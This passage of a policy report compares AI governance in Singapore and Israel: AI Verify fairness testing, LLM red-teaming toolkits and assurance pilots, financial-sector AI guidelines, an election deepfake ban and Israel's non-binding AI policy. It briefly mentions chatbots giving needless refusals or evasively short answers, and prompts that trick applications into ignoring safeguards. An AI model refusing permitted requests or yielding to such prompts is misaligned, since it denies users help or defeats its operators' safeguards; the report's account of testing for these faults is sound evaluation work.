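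The lender picks a characteristic to compare, such as gender, and then uses a decision tree to choose from eight measures of error. The model predicts default, so a false positive is a creditworthy applicant whom it rejects. If the lender chooses the false positive rate, the report will show 0.10 for group A, 0.18 for group B, and a gap of 0.08, which the toolkit labels "parity". According to the standard text, parity should ideally be close to zero. For every thousand creditworthy applicants in each group, the model rejects 80 more in group B than in group A.

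The specimen report on the loan model instead uses the false discovery rate and the negative predictive value, which correspond to the last two rows of the table. A lender that copied the specimen would report gaps of 0 and 0.025 but not the gap of 0.08, even though the model is the same and the arithmetic is correct.

Because Group B has more defaulters, a model that makes mistakes can't perform equally for both groups on all three measures: the share of creditworthy people it wrongly rejects, the share of defaulters it catches, and the share of its rejections that are mistaken. The lender has to decide which inequality matters most and how large a gap is tolerable. If it considers 0.08 negligible, the standard text doesn't recommend further action. Otherwise, the text suggests looking for bias in the data, reviewing the model's settings or correcting its outputs with an algorithm. The test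 also needs the correct answers, but a lender rarely finds out whether someone it rejected would have repaid.

The program produces the report on the firm's own computer, and the firm also decides whether to send it to customers, a regulator or nobody. The foundation counts only an unmodified report from the toolkit as an AI Verify report. A firm that cuts out the fairness page can't call the result an AI Verify report, and if it skips the fairness test, the summary shows that one test was skipped.

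### Project Moonshot and the starter kits

The tests for a loan model don't suit a chatbot, because a chatbot has no fixed list of possible answers. The foundation offers a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, for applications built on large language models (LLMs). According to AI Verify Foundation (2024), Moonshot scores a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions about safety or ability. It also automates red teaming, in which a tester tries to provoke harmful answers, and compiles the results into a standard report.

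IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) explains how to choose tests and interpret their scores, which is harder than running the tests. It covers five risks: inaccurate or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that trick an application into ignoring its safeguards. The firm decides which of these matter, sets a threshold for each, runs the tests and compares the scores with the thresholds.

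Suppose a shop's chatbot answers a question about refunds with five claims, four of them correct, when a full answer would have contained eight correct claims. IMDA's method scores the answer 80% on precision (four out of five) and 50% on completeness (four out of eight). A chatbot that gives short, safe answers will do well on precision and badly on completeness, so the shop needs a threshold for each.

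IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds, arguing that a medical application needs more accuracy than a customer service one. It advises firms to set them before testing, so that they aren't tempted to adjust them to suit the results. It also recommends a threshold of zero for known cases of illegal content, such as terrorist material. Where no obvious number exists, a firm can compare its application with human staff, a competitor or an earlier version.

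One of IMDA's examples is Litmus, a service Singapore's government agencies use to test their own chatbots. It has 1,600 test prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses, so a chatbot could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. IMDA adds that a single failure on a high-stakes subject calls for investigation whatever the overall score. This is a reasonable way to combine a threshold with judgement, and it shows that the government can set a default threshold when its own agencies need one.

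Some of the tests were unfinished when the kit came out. In January 2026 IMDA was still developing benchmarks on Singapore's law, general facts about the country, and content that is harmful or illegal there. Moonshot already had a safety benchmark designed for Western contexts.

When Cai Yinzhou asked in August whether the government was extending AI Verify to AI agents, MDDI only pointed to the agentic framework. A testing guide for agents followed in October. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA consulted more than 20 companies about the guide, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Both the framework and the guide recommend that firms check an agent's steps as well as its result. AsiaOne lists four steps in testing: identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and monitoring and retesting the agent.

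### The 2025 pilot

Singapore launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 (MDDI, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, 2025). The pilot matched outside firms that specialise in testing generative AI with organisations that used it. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 deployers and 16 testers took part. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States.

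The applications included a scam checker, a bank's tool for drafting emails to clients and a road safety chatbot. Twelve of the 17 were for staff and five for outside users. All but one were already in use, at least with a limited group, so most of the testing came after launch. Deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, but content safety and breaking existing industry rules also ranked high.

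The organisers learned how hard testing is. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Fourteen testers used one LLM to mark another's answers, which is fast but requires people to check the marker. Many exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers ran only a few hundred test cases.

A few hundred test cases are likely to catch common faults but miss rare ones. If an application fails once in 100 answers, 300 test cases have about a 95% chance of revealing the fault. If it fails once in 1,000, the chance is only about 26%. A guest article in the pilot report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, gives roughly 10,000 as the number of prompts needed to catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The correct figure is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance. A chatbot with a million users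 could therefore pass a test of a few hundred cases and still give thousands of them bad answers.

The pilot's findings about the applications are mostly secret. IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the test results, and the published case studies describe methods and lessons. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the case study from Changi General Hospital, has some of the most useful detail. The hospital used an LLM to read colonoscopy reports and recommend follow-up for each patient. The hospital's tester, SoftServe, used about 100 old reports for which specialists had supplied the right answers. SoftServe checked separately whether the LLM had extracted eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, and whether its recommendation was correct.

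Sometimes the recommendation was right even though one of the facts was wrong, because different findings can lead to the same advice. Testing only the recommendation would have missed the error, which could matter for the next patient. SoftServe also found that extracting the facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. The hospital changed its prompt during the pilot only to make the LLM list the facts in a form the testing scripts could read. The case study only suggests improvements to the application, such as showing the source text beside each fact.

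PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, sent Changi Airport's public chatbot about 27,000 hostile prompts, while Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations on each topic to look for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes a plan with a baseline test, a round of improvements and a follow-up test. This is the closest the pilot came to evidence that testing changed a product, but the case study omits the improvements and the before-and-after scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot got better. The testers also had no agreed standard for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so they had to interpret the results against the airport's own expectations.

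### From pilot to sandbox

In July 2025 the pilot became a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Deployers and testers apply, the AI Verify Foundation introduces them to each other, and they agree on commercial terms. They then have three months to finish the testing and write a case study for publication, according to the foundation. IMDA doesn't charge for its help and has planned to cover part of some testers' fees.

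The rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) protect participants. Test results stay with the deployer and the tester unless either asks to share them. Regulators may observe unless the participant refuses, and no certificate is issued. Participants don't have to follow the starter kit or use Moonshot, but IMDA asks those who don't to explain why.

Participants in the pilot had asked for a way to tell good testers from bad ones. In October 2026 the foundation accredited the first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne reports that accreditation lasts one year and covers specific skills, so a firm qualified to test chatbots may not be qualified to test other systems.

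### How many firms use any of this

By May 2026 outside testers had examined 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total matches the 17 in the pilot plus the 13 in the latest group. The foundation had 200 member organisations in 2025, according to its *What's next?*.

| Figure | Who counted, and how | What it measures |
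|---|---|---|
| 200 members, 2025 | The foundation, from its own membership | Membership |
| 17 deployers in the pilot, 2025 | The foundation, as organiser | Use of outside testers |
| 30 applications tested by May 2026 | The foundation, as organiser | Use of outside testers |
| More than 60 companies commenting on the LLM starter kit | IMDA, from its public consultation | Interest in the guidance |
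| 5 accredited testing firms, October 2026 | The foundation, from applications it approved | Supply of testers |

Membership is the weakest evidence of use, although the figure of 200 is the largest. The 30 applications are better evidence because each one was tested. But firms in the pilot hired or worked with testers, and most of those testers ran their own software rather than the government's tools. Many of the participants were also foreign, so the number of Singaporean firms is well below 30, in a country with hundreds of thousands of businesses.

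None of these figures counts the firms that have completed an AI Verify report. Such a count would be hard to compile because the code is public and the program runs on the user's own computer, so a firm can use it without IMDA knowing. The figures don't measure changes in firms' conduct either, and those would also be hard to track. IMDA and the foundation compiled every figure in the table themselves, without an independent audit or survey of firms. Either would be more informative than another membership total. An auditor could sample completed checklists and ask to see the document behind each yes. A survey could ask Singaporean firms whether they had tested an AI system in the past year and what they changed afterwards.

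### Should firms choose their own tests?

The sandbox's case study on the job site JobStreet, AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, shows how much freedom a participant has. JobStreet has an LLM feature that tells job-seekers how well they fit a vacancy. The tester, AIDX, generated about 5,000 profiles of invented candidates, changing details such as race, gender or the prestige of a former employer to see whether the feature's response changed. The whole project took AIDX 40 working days. The personal attributes came from Singapore's guidelines on fair employment, but the test left out age, marital status and disability, which are in the same guidelines. The sandbox's rules also did not require JobStreet to publish the results for the attributes AIDX did test.

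Participants may have good reasons to keep the scope narrow. AIDX and JobStreet listed cost among their difficulties, and each extra attribute means generating and marking more profiles. But a firm that suspects a problem with how its system treats older candidates is equally free to leave age out of the test.

In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), Manoj Harjani doubts that existing laws and voluntary guidelines are enough for the more serious risks of AI. He also argues that too little work has addressed deliberate attacks on AI systems, as opposed to accidental bias. IMDA's starter kit now has a section on such attacks, which addresses part of this criticism, but firms can still ignore the advice.

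The government's defenders reply that tests have to mature before anyone can require them. Lim adds that firms can then build to requirements they can test instead of guessing at the law. The pilot supports the defenders' argument for chatbots. Participants asked for standards that would let two testers reach the same result on the same system, which implies that they couldn't count on this in 2025, so a legal pass mark for chatbots would have been arbitrary.

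The reply is weaker for the loan model. Lenders have been able to calculate false positive rates for decades. The remaining question is which inequality matters most, which Parliament or a regulator could decide but further testing can't. A modest rule could avoid the question by requiring lenders to calculate and disclose several measures, with no pass mark. The lender in the example would then have to publish the 0.08 along with the 0 and the 0.025.

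The reply also assumes that the government is learning. IMDA has learned how firms design tests and has used this to improve its starter kit. But it doesn't ask for results, so it hasn't learned how often applications fail or by how much, which it would want to know before setting any legal standard. Firms probably take part because of the confidentiality, so demanding every result might drive them out of the sandbox. IMDA could instead ask for anonymous totals of how many applications missed their own thresholds and how many deployers then made changes.

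A requirement for outside testing would also be limited by the number of testers. If each of the five accredited firms had ten full-time testers and every project took 40 working days, as JobStreet's did, the firms could together test about 275 applications a year.

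## Where Singapore put legal force behind its guidance

IMDA doesn't ask firms for their test results, but the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, can check those of banks because it licenses and inspects them. Its advice on AI was once as loose as IMDA's, but in October 2026 MAS issued formal guidelines with start dates. Singapore backs some other rules with criminal penalties. Parliament has banned deepfakes of election candidates, and companies that run essential services have security duties whether or not they use AI.

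### Eight years of financial guidance

MAS and the financial industry agreed on four principles for AI in 2018: fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Fairness proved hard to apply. Gradient Institute, a research institute that worked on the problem, notes on its page *Monetary Authority of Singapore* that the principles gave no help in choosing among the many measures of fairness, a choice the lender in the AI Verify example also faced. MAS convened more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms to work on the principles, and a team that included HSBC and UOB spent 2020 on a method just for assessing fairness.

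MAS then reviewed how selected firms applied the fairness principles and published recommendations in June 2022, according to Waystone's *Regulatory Updates June 2022* (2022). In mid-2024 it reviewed how selected banks managed AI risks more broadly, and *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes the good practices it found. MAS based its draft guidelines on these practices. It consulted on the draft from November 2025 to January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Between the consultation and the final version, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms produced a handbook on managing AI risks, with case studies.

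The guidelines cover every financial institution and every kind of AI, including agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of AI from outside suppliers, and do all of this in proportion to the risk.

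The MAS guidelines on AI risk management do not apply yet. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that firms should meet the first half of the expectations, on oversight and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 for the second half, on controls over each AI system's life cycle and on staff capabilities. The draft had proposed a single 12-month transition, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), so firms gained a year for the second half. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

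### What a guideline means to a bank

A MAS guideline counts as voluntary guidance because ignoring one is not a crime and brings no civil penalty. But how well a firm observes a guideline can affect MAS's assessment of how risky the firm is, according to AML-CFT, a compliance website that reproduces MAS's classification of its own instruments.

| MAS instrument | Whom it addresses | What can follow if a firm ignores it |
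|---|---|---|
| Circular | Anyone MAS sends it to | Nothing, since it has no legal effect |
| Guideline | A class of firms | No offence or fine, but a worse risk assessment and demands for improvement |
| Notice | A class of firms | Criminal prosecution |
| Directive | Usually one firm | Criminal prosecution, if MAS has specified it |

Suppose MAS inspects a bank in 2029 and finds that nobody has tested its fraud model since launch, and that the model has been freezing honest customers' accounts. MAS can't fine the bank for departing from the guidelines. It can require the bank to correct the problem, as Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains for existing guidelines on outsourcing and technology risk. If the bank stalls, MAS can move up the enforcement pyramid and issue a directive that legally binds that one bank.

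MAS can also use banks to put pressure on foreign AI developers that it doesn't license. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the new guidelines make financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even when a third party developed or operates it. Baker McKenzie notes that MAS can already require a firm to change an outsourcing arrangement or bring the work back in-house. A developer that refuses to answer a bank's questions could therefore lose the bank as a customer.

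That pressure has limits. MAS found in its 2024 review that suppliers may be reluctant to disclose information about their training data or algorithms. Banks were responding by testing the models themselves, planning for failures, and writing audit rights into contracts. These measures protect the bank but don't make the developer change its model.

Industry treated the draft as more than advice. In February 2026, the law firm Simmons & Simmons described items that firms "will have to implement" (*MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2026). ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 members across Asia's financial industry, sent MAS a 13-page response. It supported the overall approach but said MAS should not mandate the dedicated committee that the draft proposed for firms with material AI risk. It also asked MAS to let foreign banks rely on committees and senior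 risk officers outside Singapore. Companies comment on IMDA's frameworks too, but they would have little reason to ask for exemptions from a document they could safely ignore.

ASIFMA's sharpest complaint was about the inventory, a list of every AI use in the firm. It warned of an "immense operational burden" and suggested full entries only for higher-risk uses. A hypothetical large bank with 1,000 AI uses would need 3,000 hours at three hours per entry, a little under two years of one person's work. If only 100 uses needed full entries and the rest took half an hour each, the total would fall to 750 hours. Neither total is immense for a large bank. The complaint is stronger for software whose suppliers keep adding AI features, because the list would be out of date as soon as the firm finished it.

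ASIFMA also argued that MAS shouldn't treat complexity as a main sign of risk. A simple formula that rejects loan applicants can do more harm than an elaborate chatbot that helps staff reset passwords. ASIFMA is right about impact, but complexity makes errors harder to find. Most banks in the 2024 review made developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, and some required a simpler rival model to measure how much the complexity helped.

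### Whether banks changed what they do

The 2024 review is better evidence of what companies do than anything available for AI Verify, because MAS collected its information directly from banks. Most had reviewed their policies and updated them where necessary as their use of AI grew. Most kept formal AI inventories, though a small number still used spreadsheets. Banks required independent validation or review before launching riskier AI, and most used a lighter peer review for the rest.

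But MAS was gathering good practices to share, and it published no counts or comparison with earlier years. It also looked only at selected banks, which may be better run than small fund managers or insurers. Banks had been managing the risks of statistical models long before 2018, and most built their AI controls on the ones they already had for those models. They might have added AI controls without any principles from MAS, especially after ChatGPT drew their directors' attention to AI.

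MAS's influence is clearest in the central statements that most banks had written on fair, ethical, accountable and transparent AI, the same four words used in the 2018 principles. Some banks had gone further and mapped the statements to specific controls and to the departments responsible for them. In its letter, ASIFMA also objected to a new oversight committee on the grounds that most firms already had bodies doing that work, which suggests that the guidelines will change less at large banks than at smaller firms.

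The evidence on data governance is firmer. Regulation Asia's *Monetary Authority of Singapore* reported in May 2024 that banks MAS had inspected for weaknesses in data governance had fixed them or were doing so. The inspections show banks correcting faults that a regulator found, though they weren't about AI. MAS could produce similar evidence for AI, this time with numbers, by reviewing the same banks again after October 2028.

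### The ban on election deepfakes

Parliament made its election rule binding from the start. The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, passed in October 2024, bans online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they didn't say or do. The ban applies only if some members of the public would reasonably believe the content. MDDI says the Act is meant to prevent the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content of candidates.

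The ban covers fakes whether or not they were made with AI, including video altered by hand in ordinary editing software. The Act therefore doesn't have to define AI, a term that MAS's 2024 review found ambiguous even under widely accepted definitions. The ban also covers flattering fakes, as well as sharing an existing fake or paying to promote one. It doesn't cover obvious cartoons or private messages between individuals.

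Singapore's ban on deepfakes of election candidates applies only from the day the government issues the writ of election until polls close, which in 2025 was from 15 April to 3 May. Before nomination day, it protects only prospective candidates who have paid their election deposit and agreed to let the Elections Department publish their names. Other laws, such as the one on false news, may apply to fakes released before the writ.

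The Returning Officer, who runs the election, can order the person who posted a fake to remove it, or order a social media company or internet provider to block it. A social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Anyone else faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Candidates can ask for a review of a suspected fake, but a candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration commits an offence and can lose the seat.

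A million-dollar fine is small for a global platform, but it is enough to make complying with the order worthwhile, because deleting one video takes almost no effort. The government didn't need to ask any developer to rebuild a video generator, and Singapore's market is too small to have made one do so.

The deepfake ban seems to have been little used in its first campaign, the 2025 general election. The most prominent order of that election concerned Facebook posts by foreigners, which IMDA told Meta to block under a separate rule against foreign election advertising. No prosecution under the deepfake ban drew comparable attention. The ban may have deterred people, or few people may have wanted to make deepfakes even without it. One campaign of less than three weeks isn't enough to tell which.

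### Security advice and security duties

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024, with a companion guide. They advise organisations on how to protect an AI system, from design to retirement, against attacks such as tampering with its training data. In October 2025, CSA released an addendum on AI agents for public consultation, according to HSF Kramer. Both the guidelines and the addendum are advisory, and ignoring them breaks no law.

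The Cybersecurity Act of 2018 covers critical information infrastructure, the computer systems that essential services such as electricity, water and health care rely on. Once CSA designates such a system, its owner has to assess the risks every year, have the system audited at least every two years, and report serious incidents within two hours of learning of them. An owner that fails to report can be fined up to S$100,000, and an individual can face up to two years in prison.

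Suppose an electricity company uses one AI agent to help control the grid and another to sort job applications. The Act covers the first agent as part of a designated system, though it doesn't single out AI. If an attacker takes over that agent and shuts down a substation, the company must tell CSA within two hours. The security advice for the second agent has not been binding, although a leak of applicants' details could still breach data protection law.

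That difference is about to narrow. According to Rajah & Tann's *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026), owners of critical infrastructure must obtain the highest level of the Cyber Trust Mark, a security certificate, by the end of 2027 for other systems that support their business. By the end of 2026, their auditors must obtain the same level and licensed cybersecurity providers a lower one. CSA introduced the mark as a voluntary certificate and later widened it to include AI security.

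Security standards for home routers also went from voluntary to mandatory. CSA's labelling scheme rates the security of connected devices in levels. Most manufacturers can choose whether to join, but routers must meet the first level, and the government will raise this to the second by 2027. CSA is considering a similar requirement for internet-connected cameras.

These cases support Lim's description of regulators who learn what works before they mandate it. They also suggest why Singapore hasn't made its AI frameworks mandatory. A product or company either meets a given level of a security certificate or doesn't, so CSA could name a level and a deadline. AI Verify has no pass mark, and the agentic framework doesn't specify a payment limit, so firms wouldn't know what they had to achieve even if Parliament made either compulsory.

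### Laws that apply to AI anyway

Several general laws apply to AI much as they apply to any other tool. The Personal Data Protection Act, for example, covers personal data whether a clerk or a model uses it. In March 2024, the PDPC published advice on what firms should tell consumers when seeking consent to use personal data in AI systems, and on the duties of outside developers who handle that data for clients. Firms have more reason to heed this advice than IMDA's advice on agents, because the PDPC also enforces the Act.

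Employment law will work similarly. Until the Workplace Fairness Act takes effect, which HSF Kramer expected in 2026 or 2027, job applicants who suspect that a hiring tool discriminated against them can complain to TAFEP, the fair employment watchdog. TAFEP's guidelines already call for hiring on merit.

Singapore has intervened more directly against online harms. The Online Criminal Harms Act lets police disrupt scams, including those that use AI. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act sets up an Online Safety Commission to deal with harms such as harassment and publishing someone's private details. Conventus Law expected the commission to be in place by June 2026. According to HSF Kramer, a criminal law bill that had its second reading in November 2025 explicitly covers the use of generative AI to make child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

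Singapore's approach in health is closer to its approach in finance. The Ministry of Health issued guidelines on AI in 2021 and replaced them in March 2026 with a version for developers, organisations that deploy AI and people who use it. The guidelines complement existing law, which requires hospitals to be licensed and some diagnostic software to be registered as a medical device. A hospital does not break a rule just by ignoring the guidelines, but if its software gives a patient the wrong diagnosis, the ministry and the medical device regulator already have powers over the hospital and the product.

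### When advice becomes law

Singapore mostly makes rules binding when the harm is clear, the offender is known and a regulator already exists, though each of these conditions needs some qualification.

A fake speech by a candidate and an attack on a power station are clear harms. The harms from a bank's AI can be as vague as those from a shop's, but MAS can act on them because it supervises the whole bank and doesn't need a separate case for regulating AI.

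Whoever makes an election deepfake may be anonymous or abroad, so the law lets the government order the platform to act. It can enforce this without identifying the culprit, as long as someone within its reach can stop the harm with reasonable effort. The police similarly disrupt scams without first catching the scammers.

Binding rules are much easier to introduce when a regulator already exists, since MAS and CSA already had staff, powers and a list of firms. An existing regulator isn't essential, though, because Parliament created a new commission for online harms.

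IMDA has only voluntary guidelines on what firms should disclose about their chatbots' abilities, limits and safeguards. In September 2026, the MP Cassandra Lee asked whether the government was considering making disclosure compulsory for sensitive uses, such as health care and services for children. MDDI (2026) referred her to the three factors it had given in July and made no commitment.

A chatbot might give teenagers advice about eating disorders without a notice that it can't handle emergencies. The app usually makes it easy to identify the company responsible. IMDA and the health ministry both exist, and adding a notice costs very little. The second and third conditions therefore hold, and the case for waiting depends on the first. It is hard to trace an injury to a missing notice, and when Lee asked, IMDA had only recently published the guidelines.

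The lack of proven harm is a fairly weak reason not to require labels on AI applications. When Teo announced in early 2026 that the government would study such labels, she compared them to those on food and medicine. Singapore requires labels on packaged food without waiting for proof that a missing label has made someone ill.

Another explanation, though it can't be the whole one, is that some of the people harmed have more influence than others. Election deepfakes threaten candidates, and the politicians who voted on the ban expected to be candidates themselves. Teenagers who use chatbots have no comparable influence. But households with insecure routers aren't an organised group either, and a binding rule protects them.

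The router rule used an existing standard with levels, while in its chatbot guidelines IMDA asks firms to explain their products in their own words. IMDA could turn part of the guidelines into yes-or-no requirements, for example that a chatbot must state which uses it isn't suitable for and give an emergency contact if it offers health advice. Parliament would then have a standard it could make compulsory.

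## Israel: guidance addressed to regulators

*Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, advises regulators such as the banking supervisor and the Health Ministry on whether to make rules for AI and what kind to make. Singapore's frameworks, by contrast, are written for the firms that build or use AI. Israel's policy should affect firms later, through the regulators' decisions. The ministry calls the approach "responsible innovation", meaning that innovation and ethics can support each other.

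### How a regulator would use it

If an Israeli bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, the banking supervisor has to work out under the policy whether existing rules are enough. The ministry offers six principles for doing so.

| Principle | What the regulator should do | The supervisor and the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators lead | Judge the need for rules in its own field, within a common government policy | Check whether banking and consumer law already covers unfair refusals |
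| Fit with other countries | Stay consistent with leading countries and international bodies where possible | Look at the EU's rules, which treat credit scoring as high-risk |
| Rules that match the risk | Weigh the risk of each use against its benefits and existing safeguards | Demand more of the loan model than of a program that sorts emails |
| Small steps | Develop rules gradually and try them out in pilots | Let one bank test a way of explaining refusals |
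| Soft tools | Prefer standards, recommendations and self-regulation when possible | Publish a recommendation before issuing a binding directive |
| Consultation | Involve industry, academics, civil society and the public | Ask lenders and consumer groups for comments |

The principles can conflict. The EU's duties for credit scoring are binding, so a supervisor who wants to align with the EU would write a binding rule, while one who prefers soft tools would write a recommendation. The ministry doesn't rank the principles, so the supervisor has to choose.

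### Seven problems and six ethical principles

The ministry names seven problems for regulators to consider: discrimination, human oversight, explainability, disclosure, safety, accountability and privacy. It calls them "challenges" because it wants regulators to weigh the benefits of AI along with the risks. A loan model might use an applicant's address as a stand-in for ethnic origin, but a well-designed model could be fairer than the loan officer it replaced. Human oversight catches mistakes but uses up some of the time automation saves. Explanations help applicants who are refused loans, but they can be expensive and may reveal trade secrets.

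The privacy problem is partly a conflict with existing law. Developers want large amounts of old data for training, while privacy rules require companies to delete personal information after a time. Developers may also want to train on data that people provided for another purpose.

The policy then recommends six ethical principles, adapted from those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They are growth and Israeli leadership in innovation, respect for people's rights and dignity, equality, transparency, safety, and accountability. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy* describes some of these, such as the first, as closer to goals than to ethical principles.

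Under the transparency principle, people should learn that they are dealing with AI, or that AI is helping to decide something about them, and should get an explanation they can understand. But this applies only "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases", and the ministry lists intellectual property and technical limits among the relevant factors, so a bank that didn't want to explain a refusal could cite either.

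The ministry also states that the principles don't bind regulators or organisations and that nobody should use them to interpret the law. If a rejected applicant sued an Israeli bank for ignoring the equality principle, the bank could cite this disclaimer in its defence. Singapore's privacy regulator, by contrast, told firms that adopting its framework would help them show that they handle data accountably.

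The policy promises periodic reviews of whether Israel needs a general AI law, but the ministry set no date for the first review and no criteria for deciding.

### Why Israel did not write a law

The ministry's stated reasons are mostly about business. It wants to lower regulatory barriers, give firms more legal certainty, and keep Israel's rules consistent with those of leading countries so that Israeli products can cross borders easily. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that an Israeli AI law might come to differ from foreign rules, and exporters would then have to obey both.

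This is a bigger concern in Israel than in most countries. According to 2023 figures that IAPP cites, high-tech firms produce 18% of Israel's GDP, nearly twice the industry's share in the United States. They account for half of all exports and employ more than 400,000 people.

Still, the argument only works against a law that differs from foreign ones. An Israeli company selling recruitment software in Germany has to meet the EU's requirements whatever the Knesset, Israel's parliament, does. A law that copied those requirements would cost it little, although a company that sold only in Israel would face new costs. According to the IAPP article, contracts with foreign customers will probably do the most to push Israeli firms towards responsible practices, and government policy will have only a marginal effect. If so, Israelis dealing with products made for the home market will have the least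 protection.

Israel may also have chosen guidance because it finds this kind of law hard to pass. The Israel Tech Policy Institute notes that governments had been trying to reform the privacy law since 2011 through a series of narrow amendments. Israel's choice may therefore reflect preference less than Singapore's does, since Singapore can legislate quickly.

### What the critics wanted

The ministry published a draft for comment in October 2022. The Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank in Jerusalem, replied that voluntary principles weren't enough. Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion on the Principles of Policy, Regulation and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that companies will follow principles that suit them. A developer wants its product to be reliable anyway, because customers expect it, but a credit-scoring company has less reason to worry about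 discrimination if nobody can see how its model reaches its scores.

Their example is face recognition. In 2020 IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or limited sales to police, but a smaller company, Clearview AI, kept selling to them. A year later, reporters found that police in at least 24 countries had used its product. Voluntary restraint by the big firms seems to have left the market to a company whose whole business was the controversial technology.

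They also think the ministry's enthusiasm for regulatory sandboxes is misplaced. A sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision while a regulator relaxes some of the rules, so without rules there is nothing to relax. This is a good point about unregulated products, such as a general chatbot. It's weaker for banking or medicine, where a company might want relief from many existing rules.

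They respond to the argument about exports by saying that Israel could become a "backyard" where companies test what richer markets forbid. They cite a 2022 study that linked new privacy laws in Europe and California to a shift of clinical trials towards countries with weaker protection. They also describe a proposal from the same year to protect personal data from the EU better than Israelis' own data, so that Europe would keep treating Israel as a safe destination for data. The proposal is hard to defend except on trade grounds, and it shows what can happen when a government cares about foreign rules only because of exports.

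The institute therefore wanted a general law combined with sector rules, and non-binding tools until the legislation was ready. It said Israel should at least adopt the bans in the EU's draft AI Act, including those on live face recognition by police and social scoring by public authorities, with narrow exceptions for national security. It also wanted the Justice Ministry to take over, because the Innovation Ministry's job is to promote industry.

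They also objected that the draft ignored the government's own use of AI. Public bodies use AI in decisions about welfare, tax and policing, where a mistake can do more harm than a bad product recommendation and citizens can't switch to a competitor. The state is also a large customer, so the standards in its tenders influence what private developers build.

Tachlith, a policy institute, and the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center at the Hebrew University sent a joint response to the draft. They didn't want a European-style law, which they thought would cost local industry too much, but they complained that the draft gave regulators a choice of tools and no common policy. They were particularly worried about general-purpose AI. A chatbot may answer questions about loans, illnesses and homework, so the banking supervisor and the health and education ministries could each assume that another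 was responsible for it.

They proposed a national "regulator of regulators" that would set binding policy for AI uses spanning several industries, issue guidelines to sector regulators, and hear complaints about those regulators' decisions. They doubted that a purely advisory body would ever have "teeth".

The two institutes also wanted every regulator to use the same method, which they took from the legal scholars Crootof and Ard. For software that reads medical scans, for example, the regulator first identifies what is unclear: whether existing rules cover the software, whether applying them would serve their purpose, or whether the health authorities have the powers and expertise to decide. It then chooses whether to allow or restrict the software in the meantime. Finally, it extends the old rules, writes new ones or sets up a new regime.

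They also asked for binding liability where AI directly affects fundamental rights and holding back early would make later regulation difficult. They gave the example of social media, where American law shielded platforms from liability for what users post. By the time the damage became apparent, the platforms' filtering algorithms were shaping what billions of people could say and see.

The final policy met few of these requests:

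| Request | Policy of December 2023 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A general AI law (Israel Democracy Institute) | Sector rules, with periodic reviews of the need for a law | No |
| At least the EU's bans (Israel Democracy Institute) | No list of banned uses | No |
| Rules for government's own AI (Israel Democracy Institute) | Private sector only, with a separate policy in preparation | No |
| Leadership by the Justice Ministry (Israel Democracy Institute) | Justice Ministry as partner, with the Innovation Ministry in the chair | Partly |
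| A national regulator with binding powers (Tachlith and Federmann) | A center that advises and coordinates | No |
| One method for all regulators (Tachlith and Federmann) | A shared risk management tool, still to be developed | Partly |
| Liability where AI affects fundamental rights (Tachlith and Federmann) | Accountability as a non-binding principle | No |

The advisory center and the later look at legislation were both in the 2022 draft, so neither was a concession to the critics.

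### Whether the government delivered

The AI Policy Coordination Center is essential to the plan because regulators without AI specialists need expert advice. According to the IAPP article, it is doubtful that any regulator except perhaps the privacy authority could write its own AI guidance, let alone enforce it. The center was also supposed to monitor whether regulators followed the policy and to update it.

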